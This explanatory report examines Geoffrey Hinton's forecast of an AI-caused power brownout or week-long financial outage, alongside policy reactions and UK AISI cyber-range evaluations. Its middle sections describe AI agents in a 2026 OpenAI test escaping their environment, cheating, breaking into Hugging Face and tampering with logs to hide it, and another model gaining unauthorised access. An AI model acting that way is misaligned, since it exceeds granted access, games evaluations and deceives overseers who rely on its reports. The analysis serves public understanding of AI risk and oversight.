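# Geoffrey Hinton's November 2026 forecast of AI-caused power cuts and a week-long financial outage

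## What Hinton forecast, and what the words mean

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist who did much of the early work on artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections. Today's AI systems are networks of this kind. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work in this field, and the press often calls him the "godfather of AI". He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, according to Newpost's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προειδοποιεί* (2026).

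The Guardian published an interview with Hinton on 3 November 2026. Glas Srpske's *Veliko upozorenje nobelovca* (2026) reports that Hinton, who is 78, spoke before a screening of a new documentary about AI. Much of what he said concerned the longer term. He expects people to know within a decade, possibly sooner, whether they can manage the risks of AI. He foresees "radical abundance" if they can, and mass unemployment, a huge gap between rich and poor, and social breakdown if they can't. He said he was not a "doomer", but that humanity might have been better off without AI. He accused the heads of the big AI companies of understanding the risks but putting money first. He also wants independent experts to check the most powerful models before release, much as American regulators check new medicines.

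Amid all this he made a forecast with a date on it, and newspapers in many countries picked it up.

### The forecast

Outside the Guardian itself, the fullest English quotations are in Landymore's *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (2026), published by the technology site Futurism. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," Hinton told the Guardian, and he thought this "may be enough" to make people pay attention. One of his examples was an AI-powered attack on an energy-generating system that "causes a massive brownout". The other, in the wording of EconoTimes' *Hinton Warns AI Could Brown Out Power Grids and Disrupt Finance* (2026), was an event that takes the financial system offline for a week. "We could recover from it," Hinton said, but it would make "them", meaning "world leaders other than Trump", sit up. He didn't necessarily mean a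 nuclear accident when he said "Chernobyl".

"We'll see" is a flat prediction. Hinton put no probability on it, and the only hedge in his sentence, "may", applies to the political effect rather than the disaster. Several outlets added a hedge to the disaster. EconoTimes reported that he believed a major incident "could occur". Szily (2026), writing for the Hungarian news site 444, translated the quotation as saying that the Chernobyl *may* come this year or next. Szily's headline is bolder than the translation, with Hinton expecting the first worldwide act of AI sabotage within 14 months, which is the time from the interview to the end of 2027.

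Hinton gave the two outages as examples. Another AI-caused disaster of similar size, such as a long failure of the telephone network, would presumably count too, so the forecast is easier to fulfil and harder to refute than the headlines suggest. But these are the only cases he named in the passage that the outlets reported, so they are the fair ones to test.

By saying "We could recover from it", Hinton also limited his forecast for 2026 and 2027 to something that societies survive and learn from. He has a separate worry that AI might one day wipe people out, and the reports don't always distinguish the two. According to Newpost, he rejected the idea that AI will become conscious and kill everyone like a film villain. Later that month Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him for Channel 4 News whether AI might exterminate mankind,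 and he answered that there was "a significant chance of that". The two statements are compatible, since he might expect extinction to happen in some other way.

### Where the reports differ

The reports disagree most about how many disasters Hinton described. EconoTimes and Szily both describe two, which EconoTimes gives as an attack on the grid and "another incident" that disables finance. Landymore describes one chain of events, in which the attack causes a brownout and the brownout then knocks out global finance or electricity networks for a long time. In Landymore's sentence, only the words about the "massive brownout" are in quotation marks. The rest is paraphrase and leaves out the one-week duration.

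Other outlets agree with EconoTimes. *У человечества может появиться второй Чернобыль* (Antipov, 2026), a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, describes huge areas without electricity *or* a financial system paralysed for a week. The Danish report *AI-godfather slår alarm* (Madsen, 2026) describes the power vanishing *or* the banks being out of action for a week. Newpost also uses "or". This agreement proves little by itself, because all the outlets are retelling one interview. But reporters working in Russian, Danish, Greek and Hungarian are unlikely to have all split a single chain of events into two alternatives, whereas one reporter in a hurry might easily have joined two alternatives into a chain. The version with two alternative events is therefore very probably right.

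The difference changes how likely the forecast is. Suppose, for illustration, that each outage had a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and that the two were independent. The chance of at least one would be 36%. If the grid attack has to succeed and then cause the financial outage, the chance is at most 20%, and probably much lower.

The accounts differ on how large the events would be. Szily described a worldwide power cut or a hack that collapses the global payment system. Newpost limited them to one country's electricity generation or financial system, and Antipov's "huge areas" falls somewhere between. The worldwide power cut is especially doubtful because countries and regions run separate grids with limited links between them, so it would take many successful attacks at about the same time. Hinton's quoted English words don't go that far. A failure across one large country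 would fit "massive", and is a sensible minimum for counting the forecast as fulfilled.

None of Landymore, EconoTimes, Szily, Antipov, Madsen or Newpost reports Hinton mentioning frozen bank accounts. Madsen's line about banks being out of action for a week comes closest, but the wording is the reporter's. Freezes and outages are easy to confuse because both keep people from getting at their money. But a bank or a court freezes accounts deliberately, one holder at a time, while everyone else can still make payments, whereas an outage stops the system for everyone.

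### Brownouts, payment systems and other terms

A brownout is a drop in voltage, or a partial cut in supply, that leaves the grid running. Lights dim, some equipment malfunctions, and some districts may lose power temporarily. Grid operators sometimes lower the voltage on purpose when demand is too high. In a blackout, an area loses its electricity supply completely. Hinton is quoted using the milder word, but Landymore's headline has "Blackout", Madsen describes the current suddenly disappearing, and Szily used the ordinary Hungarian word for a power cut. Hinton may have been speaking loosely, since "massive brownout" is an odd phrase. But if he meant it literally, an attacker would need to do less to fulfil his forecast than most of the coverage implies.

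He was also fairly specific about the target, if the paraphrases are accurate. Landymore, Newpost and InternetUA's *«На нас чекає свій Чорнобиль»* (2026) all describe an attack on electricity generation, while EconoTimes refers to the grid in general. An attacker could target either the power stations that generate electricity or the lines and substations that carry it.

In both places the attacker would eventually have to reach operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment such as generators and substations. A break-in to a power company's office computers, which hold its email and bills, can be costly and embarrassing without causing a power cut. *AI Experts Already Doomsday Prepping* (Landymore, 2026) describes an attack on operational technology in France in the autumn of 2026, in which unknown hackers got into the refrigeration systems of hundreds of supermarkets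 and raised the temperature to as much as 122 degrees Fahrenheit (50 degrees Celsius). Food spoiled and some fires broke out. The head of one chain, Intermarché, put its losses at tens of millions of euros in a single day.

The central financial term is the payment system, which banks share to pass on and settle their customers' payments. When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the first bank sends an instruction, the second credits the right account, and the two banks settle what they owe each other. If that system stops, even financially sound banks can't send payments to customers of other banks. "The financial system" is a much broader term that includes banks, stock exchanges, insurers and more. Szily narrowed Hinton's phrase to payments, and Madsen narrowed it to banks. If a stock exchange closed for a week, it would be bad for investors, but most people could still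 buy bread. An event on the scale Hinton described would require payments or the banks themselves to fail.

An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps towards a goal by using tools such as a browser or a command line, whereas a plain chatbot answers a question. An agent can scan a network, try a password, read the error message and try something else, for hours if necessary. An AI-enabled attack is a cyberattack in which an AI system does a substantial part of the work, whether or not people direct it.

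The word "substantial" matters there. Nobody has confirmed that AI played any part in the attack on the French refrigerators. Landymore thought the hackers probably used some, since so many programmers do. By that reasoning, nearly every future cyberattack would count as an AI attack, and the next large hack of any kind would fulfill Hinton's forecast. An attack clearly counts as AI-enabled here if an agent finds the weak point and works its way through the network, but not if a criminal only has a chatbot tidy up twenty lines of code. Many real cases will fall between the two, and investigators may never learn which tools the attackers used.

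### Weapon, errant agent or breakdown

AI could cause an outage in three ways. A government or criminal gang could choose a target and use AI to do much of the work of attacking it. An AI agent could attack without being told to, because breaking into a system would help it achieve its goal. Or an AI system in ordinary use could fail without any attack. For example, a grid operator might rely on a model to predict demand, and the model might be badly wrong on the coldest night of the year.

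Hinton's words clearly cover the use of AI as a weapon. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* describes only this form of the danger, as something AI "could be used to" do.

Hinton's words very probably also cover an AI agent acting without instructions. In Landymore's paraphrase, AIs sabotage energy infrastructure "on their own or under the direction of nefarious actors", and InternetUA likewise mentions either an autonomous system or attackers using one. These are reporters' words, but Hinton's own choice of warning sign supports them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to. Hinton compared this to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a less serious nuclear accident than Chernobyl, which came later. He is unlikely to have used agents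 acting without instructions as his example of the smaller accident while excluding them from the larger one he forecast.

The two categories can overlap. As Antipov points out, OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability at the time, with some safeguards relaxed. The agents then hacked a target that nobody had picked. If a gang sent an agent to attack one bank and the agent accidentally brought down a country's payments, the outage would belong to both categories.

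An ordinary failure, with no attack behind it, may not fit Hinton's forecast. An accidental power cut wouldn't fit, because Landymore and EconoTimes both describe an attack. For a financial outage, it depends on the reporter. Szily wrote of a hack, which rules out a mere breakdown, while EconoTimes wrote of an "incident", which doesn't. Madsen's summary, an AI-related breakdown, would cover almost anything. Hinton's comparison to Chernobyl is somewhat awkward here, since nobody attacked the reactor, which exploded while the plant's own staff were running a safety test. But his examples, as most of the outlets reported them, are attacks. If a bank's own AI software went wrong and stopped payments for a week, headlines would call it "Hinton's Chernobyl", but counting it as what he forecast would be generous.

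### The premises

For Hinton to be right, several things have to be true together.

1. AI systems can do a substantial part of the work of an attack on a power system or a financial system.
2. Somebody with access to such a system wants to carry out the attack, or an agent does it without instruction.
3. The grid or the financial system is weak enough for the attack to cause a massive brownout or a week's outage, where a sturdier one would lose a few hours in one city or at one bank.
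4. All of this happens by the end of 2027.
5. The shock is enough to make world leaders act.

The first four concern the disaster, and the fifth concerns its political effect. The first four could prove right and the fifth wrong if the power cuts happened on schedule and governments carried on as before.

A chain of premises like this is less likely to hold than it seems, because the probabilities multiply. If each of the first three premises had a 70% chance of holding within the period, given the ones before it, the disaster would have about a 34% chance of happening. But the second and third premises are more likely to hold than the odds of any single attack suggest, because many attackers can try repeatedly. If each attack had a 1% chance of success, a hundred independent attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent. Defenders repair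 a hole once they have seen somebody use it, which lowers the figure, and attackers copy a method that has worked, which raises it. How plausible the forecast is depends a good deal on which of these happens faster.

The fifth premise also requires leaders to know that AI was to blame, because otherwise they won't draw a lesson about AI. After the attack on the French supermarkets, nobody could say whether AI was to blame.

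## Why he chose these two cases, and whether they would make governments act

Hinton predicted the disaster and said, in the same sentence, that it might make people pay attention. TechRadar took the main point of the interview to be that governments may not regulate AI properly until there is a serious incident.

### His reasons, stated and unstated

Hinton has said little on record about his reasoning, except that people could recover and that leaders other than Donald Trump would take notice. In Antipov's paraphrase, Hinton uses Chernobyl as an example of an accident that made people take a technology's dangers more seriously, and he thinks a big power failure or a week-long financial collapse could be a turning point in how governments treat AI safety. According to InternetUA, the comparison is instead about the scale of the consequences.

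If Chernobyl stands for scale, the outage would have to do enormous damage, but a much smaller event that frightened the right people would be enough if Chernobyl stands for a change of attitude. The English quotations favour Antipov's reading, because Hinton went straight from the word "Chernobyl" to its effect on attention, and then said that people could recover.

No outlet reports his reasons for picking electricity and finance, so what follows is inference. Both failures would affect almost everybody within hours. Nobody needs technical knowledge to notice that the lights are out or a bank card has been refused, and ministers depend on the same grid and banks as everyone else. The unemployment and inequality that he predicted in the same interview would arrive over years, while economists argued about how much of it AI had caused. Landymore notes that he has also warned recently about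 AI helping people to engineer dangerous viruses. An epidemic would get attention too, but scientists might never agree on where it came from, and a bad enough one would not meet his condition that people could recover.

The outages would be recoverable, but not harmless. People die in long power cuts when heating fails or medical equipment stops. But engineers can restart power stations, banks can reopen, and the government would still be able to hold an inquiry.

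Extinction is different in this respect. In the Channel 4 News interview with Kennedy, Hinton said a super-intelligent AI would have many ways to get rid of people if it saw them as an obstacle to its goals. He thought people could still do a lot to prevent this, but that they were "not putting nearly enough effort" into working out how to live alongside such a system. He also thinks AI is close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help.

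The two warnings fit together, although no report shows Hinton connecting them. Nobody can learn from an extinction, so any lesson has to come from a smaller disaster that happens first. If he is right that self-improving systems are close, it also has to happen soon. A survivable disaster in 2026 or 2027 would be a chance to slow AI development, as he wants. This reasoning doesn't make the disaster more likely. If anything, it calls for some caution about his date, because someone who believes the world needs a shock has a reason to expect one.

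He doesn't seem to have explained the exception for Trump either, but American policy is the obvious explanation. At a G20 meeting at the start of September 2026, US officials pressed the other members to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI, according to Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026). Trump did sign an executive order in June that, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026), asks AI companies to share new products with the government for evaluation before wider release, but it doesn't require them to. Hinton made the exception as an aside, yet it weakens his claim a lot, because many of the most important AI developers are American.

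### Earlier versions of the comparison

Hinton wasn't the first to make this argument. Late in 2025 Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, was telling interviewers that the head of a leading AI company, whom he didn't name, had described two possible outcomes to him. Either a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would force governments to regulate, or there would be no such disaster and people would eventually lose control of AI. The executive thought the disaster was the better outcome. Russell's account is second-hand, and nobody outside the conversation can check it. If it is accurate, somebody running one of these companies had reached Hinton's conclusion about a year before Hinton put a date on it. Landymore also reports that AI chief executives worry about a Chernobyl-style catastrophe, though not for Hinton's reasons.

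In February 2026 Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chose a different disaster, the Hindenburg. The German passenger airship caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people and ending public confidence in airships. Wooldridge warned that commercial pressure to release badly tested AI could lead to a similar accident, so public that people would turn away from the technology.

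After a disaster like Chernobyl, governments tighten the rules and the industry carries on under them, whereas after one like the Hindenburg, customers leave and new rules hardly matter. The first outcome looks more likely for AI. Airships already had a rival in the aeroplane, which was about to overtake them anyway, but a company that has built its work around AI has nothing obvious to go back to except hiring people.

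### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hinton thinks the warning has already come. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, and the models tried to cheat. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes how they got out of an environment that OpenAI had called "highly isolated", moved through other OpenAI systems and reached the open internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might have material related to the test, so they broke in and took information that helped them score higher.

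ABC News identifies one of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was more advanced, and OpenAI hadn't yet released it. Many copies were running at once. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports figures from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. He told the hearing that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents also spent days trying to hide their cheating, including by interfering with logs. Painter described the break-in as "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort.

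Hugging Face itself detected the attack and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the entire attack. OpenAI disclosed five days later that the agents were its own.

Antipov says the agents had reached internal resources, credentials and some private information. Booth says the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

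OpenAI had missed chances to stop the breach. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's own investigation, published in August, found that the company had seen models escaping their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company, and that models under evaluation ran on a system that nobody monitored by default. Anthropic disclosed in April that its model Mythos had also gained unauthorised access during internal use, which the company discovered when the model emailed one of its researchers.

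Antipov says that OpenAI then isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted its models' network access and monitored their behaviour more widely. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for more, including the details of the hack for others in the industry to study and $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

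The break-in was real, since the victim had found and reported it before OpenAI said anything about it. Some people still thought OpenAI was showing off, including the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who called its announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. That may be a fair description of the press release's tone.

### Why Three Mile Island

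On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread what was happening, and about half of one reactor's core melted. The building around the reactor held in nearly all the radioactive material, and most later studies found no measurable effect on the health of people nearby. But the accident showed the public that a meltdown, which the industry had treated as extremely unlikely, could happen at an ordinary American plant.

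Hinton's comparison works well up to this point. Like the 1979 accident, the Hugging Face break-in did limited harm but showed that something that had sounded theoretical could happen. Madsen and Antipov both tie the comparison to that one incident, while EconoTimes reports that Hinton compared the accident to several recent incidents involving AI agents. The missed warnings are another parallel. In 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer saw the danger and wrote memos about it, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

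The comparison is weaker on public attention, which is what Hinton cares about. Well over 100,000 people left their homes around Three Mile Island, and people across the country watched on television. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed specialists and some politicians, but most people lost nothing and had no reason to change their plans.

The nuclear history also gives no basis for predicting when the larger accident will come. Three Mile Island didn't lead to Chernobyl, which happened seven years later in a reactor of a very different design, in another country with a much more secretive government. Hinton allowed about 17 months between the break-in and the end of 2027. His reasons for expecting something so soon have to come from how fast AI is improving.

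### What governments did after the break-in

The break-in is a small test of Hinton's political claim. If a minor incident produced no reaction, it would be harder to believe that a larger one would change much.

American politicians reacted within days. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a "kill switch" bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation. The same week, Senator Bernie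 Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had written safety rules (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*).

But a bill still has to pass, and Sabin wrote on 3 September that Washington was slow to respond and that other AI bills hadn't gained much traction that session. The bill she was reporting on, the Stop Rogue AI Act, was modest. It would give the federal standards agency a year to write security standards for AI agents, and most organisations would be free to ignore them. Even if Congress had passed the bill on the day its sponsors introduced it, the standards might not have appeared until September 2027.

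At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, the debate turned to who should pay. "If you break it, you pay for it," Hawley said. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that criminal laws usually require proof of what a person intended, which is awkward when an agent acts by itself. He urged lawmakers to consider strict liability for cases where agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. The company would then pay even if nobody could prove it had been careless. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to appear. The day before the hearing, a legal group had sued OpenAI in California for an order barring its agents from other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Hawley's call for new rules put him at odds with much of his own party and with the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’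 AI agents* (2026).

Leaders abroad went further, at least in words. On 21 September the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced AI under human control. One reason it gives is that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries and the European Commission behind the call, which asks for mandatory testing and raises the possibility of an international oversight body (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits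 on AI, welcomed such calls but said the situation required practical solutions (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

On 9 November, six days after Hinton's interview appeared, governments, researchers and some of the biggest AI companies met in Paris. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that they pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) refers to a "common responsibility" to build AI that is safe, secure, useful and widely available.

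So world leaders other than Trump had begun to pay attention before any disaster comparable to Chernobyl. This gives Hinton's argument some support, because it shows that an AI incident can influence heads of government even when it barely affects the public. But if another incident produced only another declaration, it would add little to what the Hugging Face break-in had already achieved. The useful test is whether an outage would get governments to pass rules that developers have to obey.

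### What followed the nuclear accidents

After Three Mile Island, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. It reported in October 1979, seven months after the accident, blaming people and organisations more than equipment and calling for fundamental changes at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. The agency then required better training, control rooms and emergency plans. Without waiting for these changes, the electricity companies had by the end of the year founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect its members' plants. They had good reason to police each other, since another accident at any one of them would have hurt them all.

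The accident also contributed to the slump in reactor building in the United States, but utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and construction costs kept rising. The regulator didn't approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. Without the accident, that gap would probably have been shorter, but construction would still have slumped.

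Chernobyl had a different political history, because secrecy made the disaster worse. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, a conference in Vienna adopted two international conventions. One requires a country to quickly tell others about a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries help each other afterwards. Diplomats rarely work that fast, and they could do so partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already drawn up voluntary guidelines on both subjects.

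Rules about the reactors themselves took longer. Countries did not adopt an international convention on nuclear safety until 1994, and it relies mainly on them reviewing each other's reports. In 1989 plant operators set up a worldwide association on the American model. Countries also disagreed about whether to have nuclear power at all. Italians voted against it in referendums in 1987 and the country closed its plants, while France went on building. Even at Chernobyl, the last surviving reactor ran until December 2000.

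The record therefore partly supports Hinton's premise. Both accidents led to real changes within a year, and the quickest were in warning, mutual help and inspection. Binding limits on the technology came slowly or not at all. The Paris pledge to share warnings about serious AI incidents resembles the 1986 convention on notification, except that the convention is a treaty.

Nuclear power also had institutions that AI mostly lacks. The Kemeny commission could criticise a regulator in Washington that had the authority to shut a plant, and an agency in Vienna could host the diplomats. An American president who wanted to act after an AI disaster would have much less to work with. Existing law doesn't even guarantee that officials would hear about smaller incidents. Booth reports that California and New York require large AI companies to disclose a critical safety incident only if it risks killing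 or badly injuring over 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage to property. The Hugging Face break-in fell below that threshold, so the company had no legal duty to disclose it. Constantin reports that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames.

### When a disaster changes policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible disaster that pushes a problem up the political agenda. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), the standard work on the idea, examines earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or suggests that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group of people. The public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time.

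That last condition matters a great deal because people who benefit from the existing policy can usually keep a problem quiet, or at least keep it among specialists. A disaster takes away that control for a while, because everyone has seen it. Groups that already wanted change can point to the event as proof that the policy has failed, and new supporters join them. The policy's defenders try to describe the event as a freak accident or one person's mistake. The outcome depends heavily on which side is better organised.

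The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, for example, broke a deadlock in Congress, which had argued for more than a decade about who should pay for oil spills. News programmes showed pictures of oil-soaked birds, and in 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which drew on old proposals. Birkland argues that hurricanes change policy less than their damage would suggest because, unlike earthquakes, they have no organised community of experts pressing for change.

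Hinton's outages fit the description well. They would be sudden and harmful, and a prime minister would learn of them at the same time as the public. Many organised groups also have proposals on AI ready, including the bills introduced after the Hugging Face break-in and the Stubb and Støre appeal. On Birkland's account, that makes a response more likely than it would have been in 2020.

The theory has a serious limit for prediction. Many disasters look like focusing events at the time but don't change policy, and nobody can be sure which will until afterwards. In a later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland also distinguishes policy change from learning. After a shock, governments often adopt whatever proposal is already available, whether or not it addresses what went wrong.

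### Objections

The political effect of an accident doesn't follow the death toll very closely. Three Mile Island killed nobody in the short term and still changed how the United States regulates reactors. An outage that people recover from could therefore have a political effect too, even if a week without banks seems trivial beside Chernobyl. About 30 people died there within months from the explosion and acute radiation sickness, the Soviet authorities moved more than 100,000 people out in 1986, and a large area is still closed.

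Size still matters, though. In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world, but most of the disruption eased within days, and it led to little new law. A week-long outage caused by an attack, whether by a person or an AI, would be harder to forget.

Governments might blame something other than AI, which is a bigger problem for Hinton than whether the damage would be large enough. Suppose a hostile state used AI agents to black out part of a country. That country's government would probably focus on the hostile state and impose sanctions, expel diplomats or strike back. Its official report might mention the AI only briefly. If the attackers had come in through a badly secured product, the government could easily blame the supplier too. The right explanation can take years to emerge even when investigators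 can examine the wreckage. After Chernobyl, the first Soviet account put most of the blame on the operators, and an international review didn't give much more weight to the reactor's design until 1992.

One reply to this is that AI agents can leave recognisable signs. Hugging Face recognised that an autonomous system was at work before it knew whose it was. Another is that if the attackers rented a model from a commercial developer, that developer may have records of what the model did. Neither reply covers a gang that runs a downloaded model on its own computers and doesn't want to confess, whereas Hugging Face learned who was responsible because OpenAI investigated and admitted responsibility.

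The political effect therefore depends on the kind of attack. If an agent from a well-known company brought down a payment system without instructions, people would have no foreign enemy to blame and would immediately demand rules for AI developers. If soldiers or criminals used AI as a weapon, people would blame them most. Hinton's forecast covers both kinds of attack, but only an agent acting without instructions closely resembles the accident at Chernobyl.

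The reaction might also be weak. In the week after OpenAI's disclosure, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argued that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what it implied. Congress has a long record of not regulating technology companies. According to ABC News, a bipartisan group of senators recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, and Congress did little to follow up. A national power cut would put far more pressure on lawmakers than a break-in at a company most voters had never heard of. But attention fades once power is restored, and the companies that oppose new rules would still be opposing them six months later.

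Competition with China could push governments in the opposite direction from the one Hinton wants. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, argued that China wouldn't pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that the United States would fall behind if China didn't impose similar limits. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy. Gallego has a point about China's interest in control, but if Chinese hackers had just cut off the electricity in several American states, very few senators would want to make his argument, and the money would go to building stronger AI faster, for defence.

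A government acting quickly might also regulate the wrong thing. For instance, it could respond to an attack by a company's own unreleased system by restricting the models that anyone can download. After the break-in at Hugging Face, whose staff had used AI to detect and analyse the attack, Delangue instead called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Attackers would get that access too, so both sides have a case, and the weeks after a blackout would be a bad time to decide between them.

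## What AI can do in a cyberattack, and who would use it

An attack that stops a power company or a bank takes dozens of steps in the right order. The attacker has to get in, work out what is on the network, obtain passwords, move from machine to machine and reach the critical computers. Almost any chatbot can help with one of these steps, but for Hinton's forecast to come true, AI would have to get through a large part of the sequence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how far models can get, and its results changed a great deal during 2026.

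### What a cyber range measures

Researchers used to rely on "capture the flag" exercises, which test one skill at a time by having a model exploit a weakness in a target system to find a hidden piece of text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that the institute wanted something harder because these exercises were unrealistic, fairly simple, and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders do.

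A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people test attack skills. In AISI's first ranges, experts arranged machines, services and weaknesses into a chain, so that completing each step made the next one possible. The AI model starts with access to the network and then works alone. AISI records how many steps it completes and how often it finishes the whole chain. The completion rate matters more for a forecast about outages, because an attacker who gets only two thirds of the way doesn't cause one.

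### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, concluded in early 2026 that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without people, according to TechInformed. AI agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors.

That was out of date by April, when AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete all the steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next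 best model. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it access.

Cooling Tower is AISI's range for operational technology, so it is the closest of these tests to the attack on electricity that Hinton described. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the test didn't measure its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model did better a month later, completing Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

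Ten attempts are too few to show that industrial networks are twice as hard for AI as office networks. If the two ranges were equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap this large in this direction nearly one time in five. The three successes show that a model can complete a simulated attack on an industrial site, at least when the site is small and undefended. Earlier models, of the GPT-5 generation, were reliable at reading the configuration files of simulated digital substations but much worse at manipulating live systems. They improved considerably when researchers gave them specialised tools.

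AISI also estimates the length of task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the two newest models it had tested by May were well above even that trend. Over the 14 months that Hinton's forecast covers, the length would grow about eightfold at the faster rate and a little over threefold at the slower one. AISI warns against treating the curve as a forecast. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the best models had already more or less mastered them.

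### Zero Energy

The builders of The Last Ones planted weaknesses in it for a model to find. For the next test, AISI spent five months building a network without planted weaknesses. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI published the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

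*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, although the name suggests a power company. Its Windows computers are in three separate groups, for the offices, the administrators and the researchers. AISI told the model to gain administrative control of the research computers and gave it no hints.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate of 75% would succeed in all of them only about 3% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18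 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A hundred GPT-6.2 Astra runs at the median price would cost $16,800.

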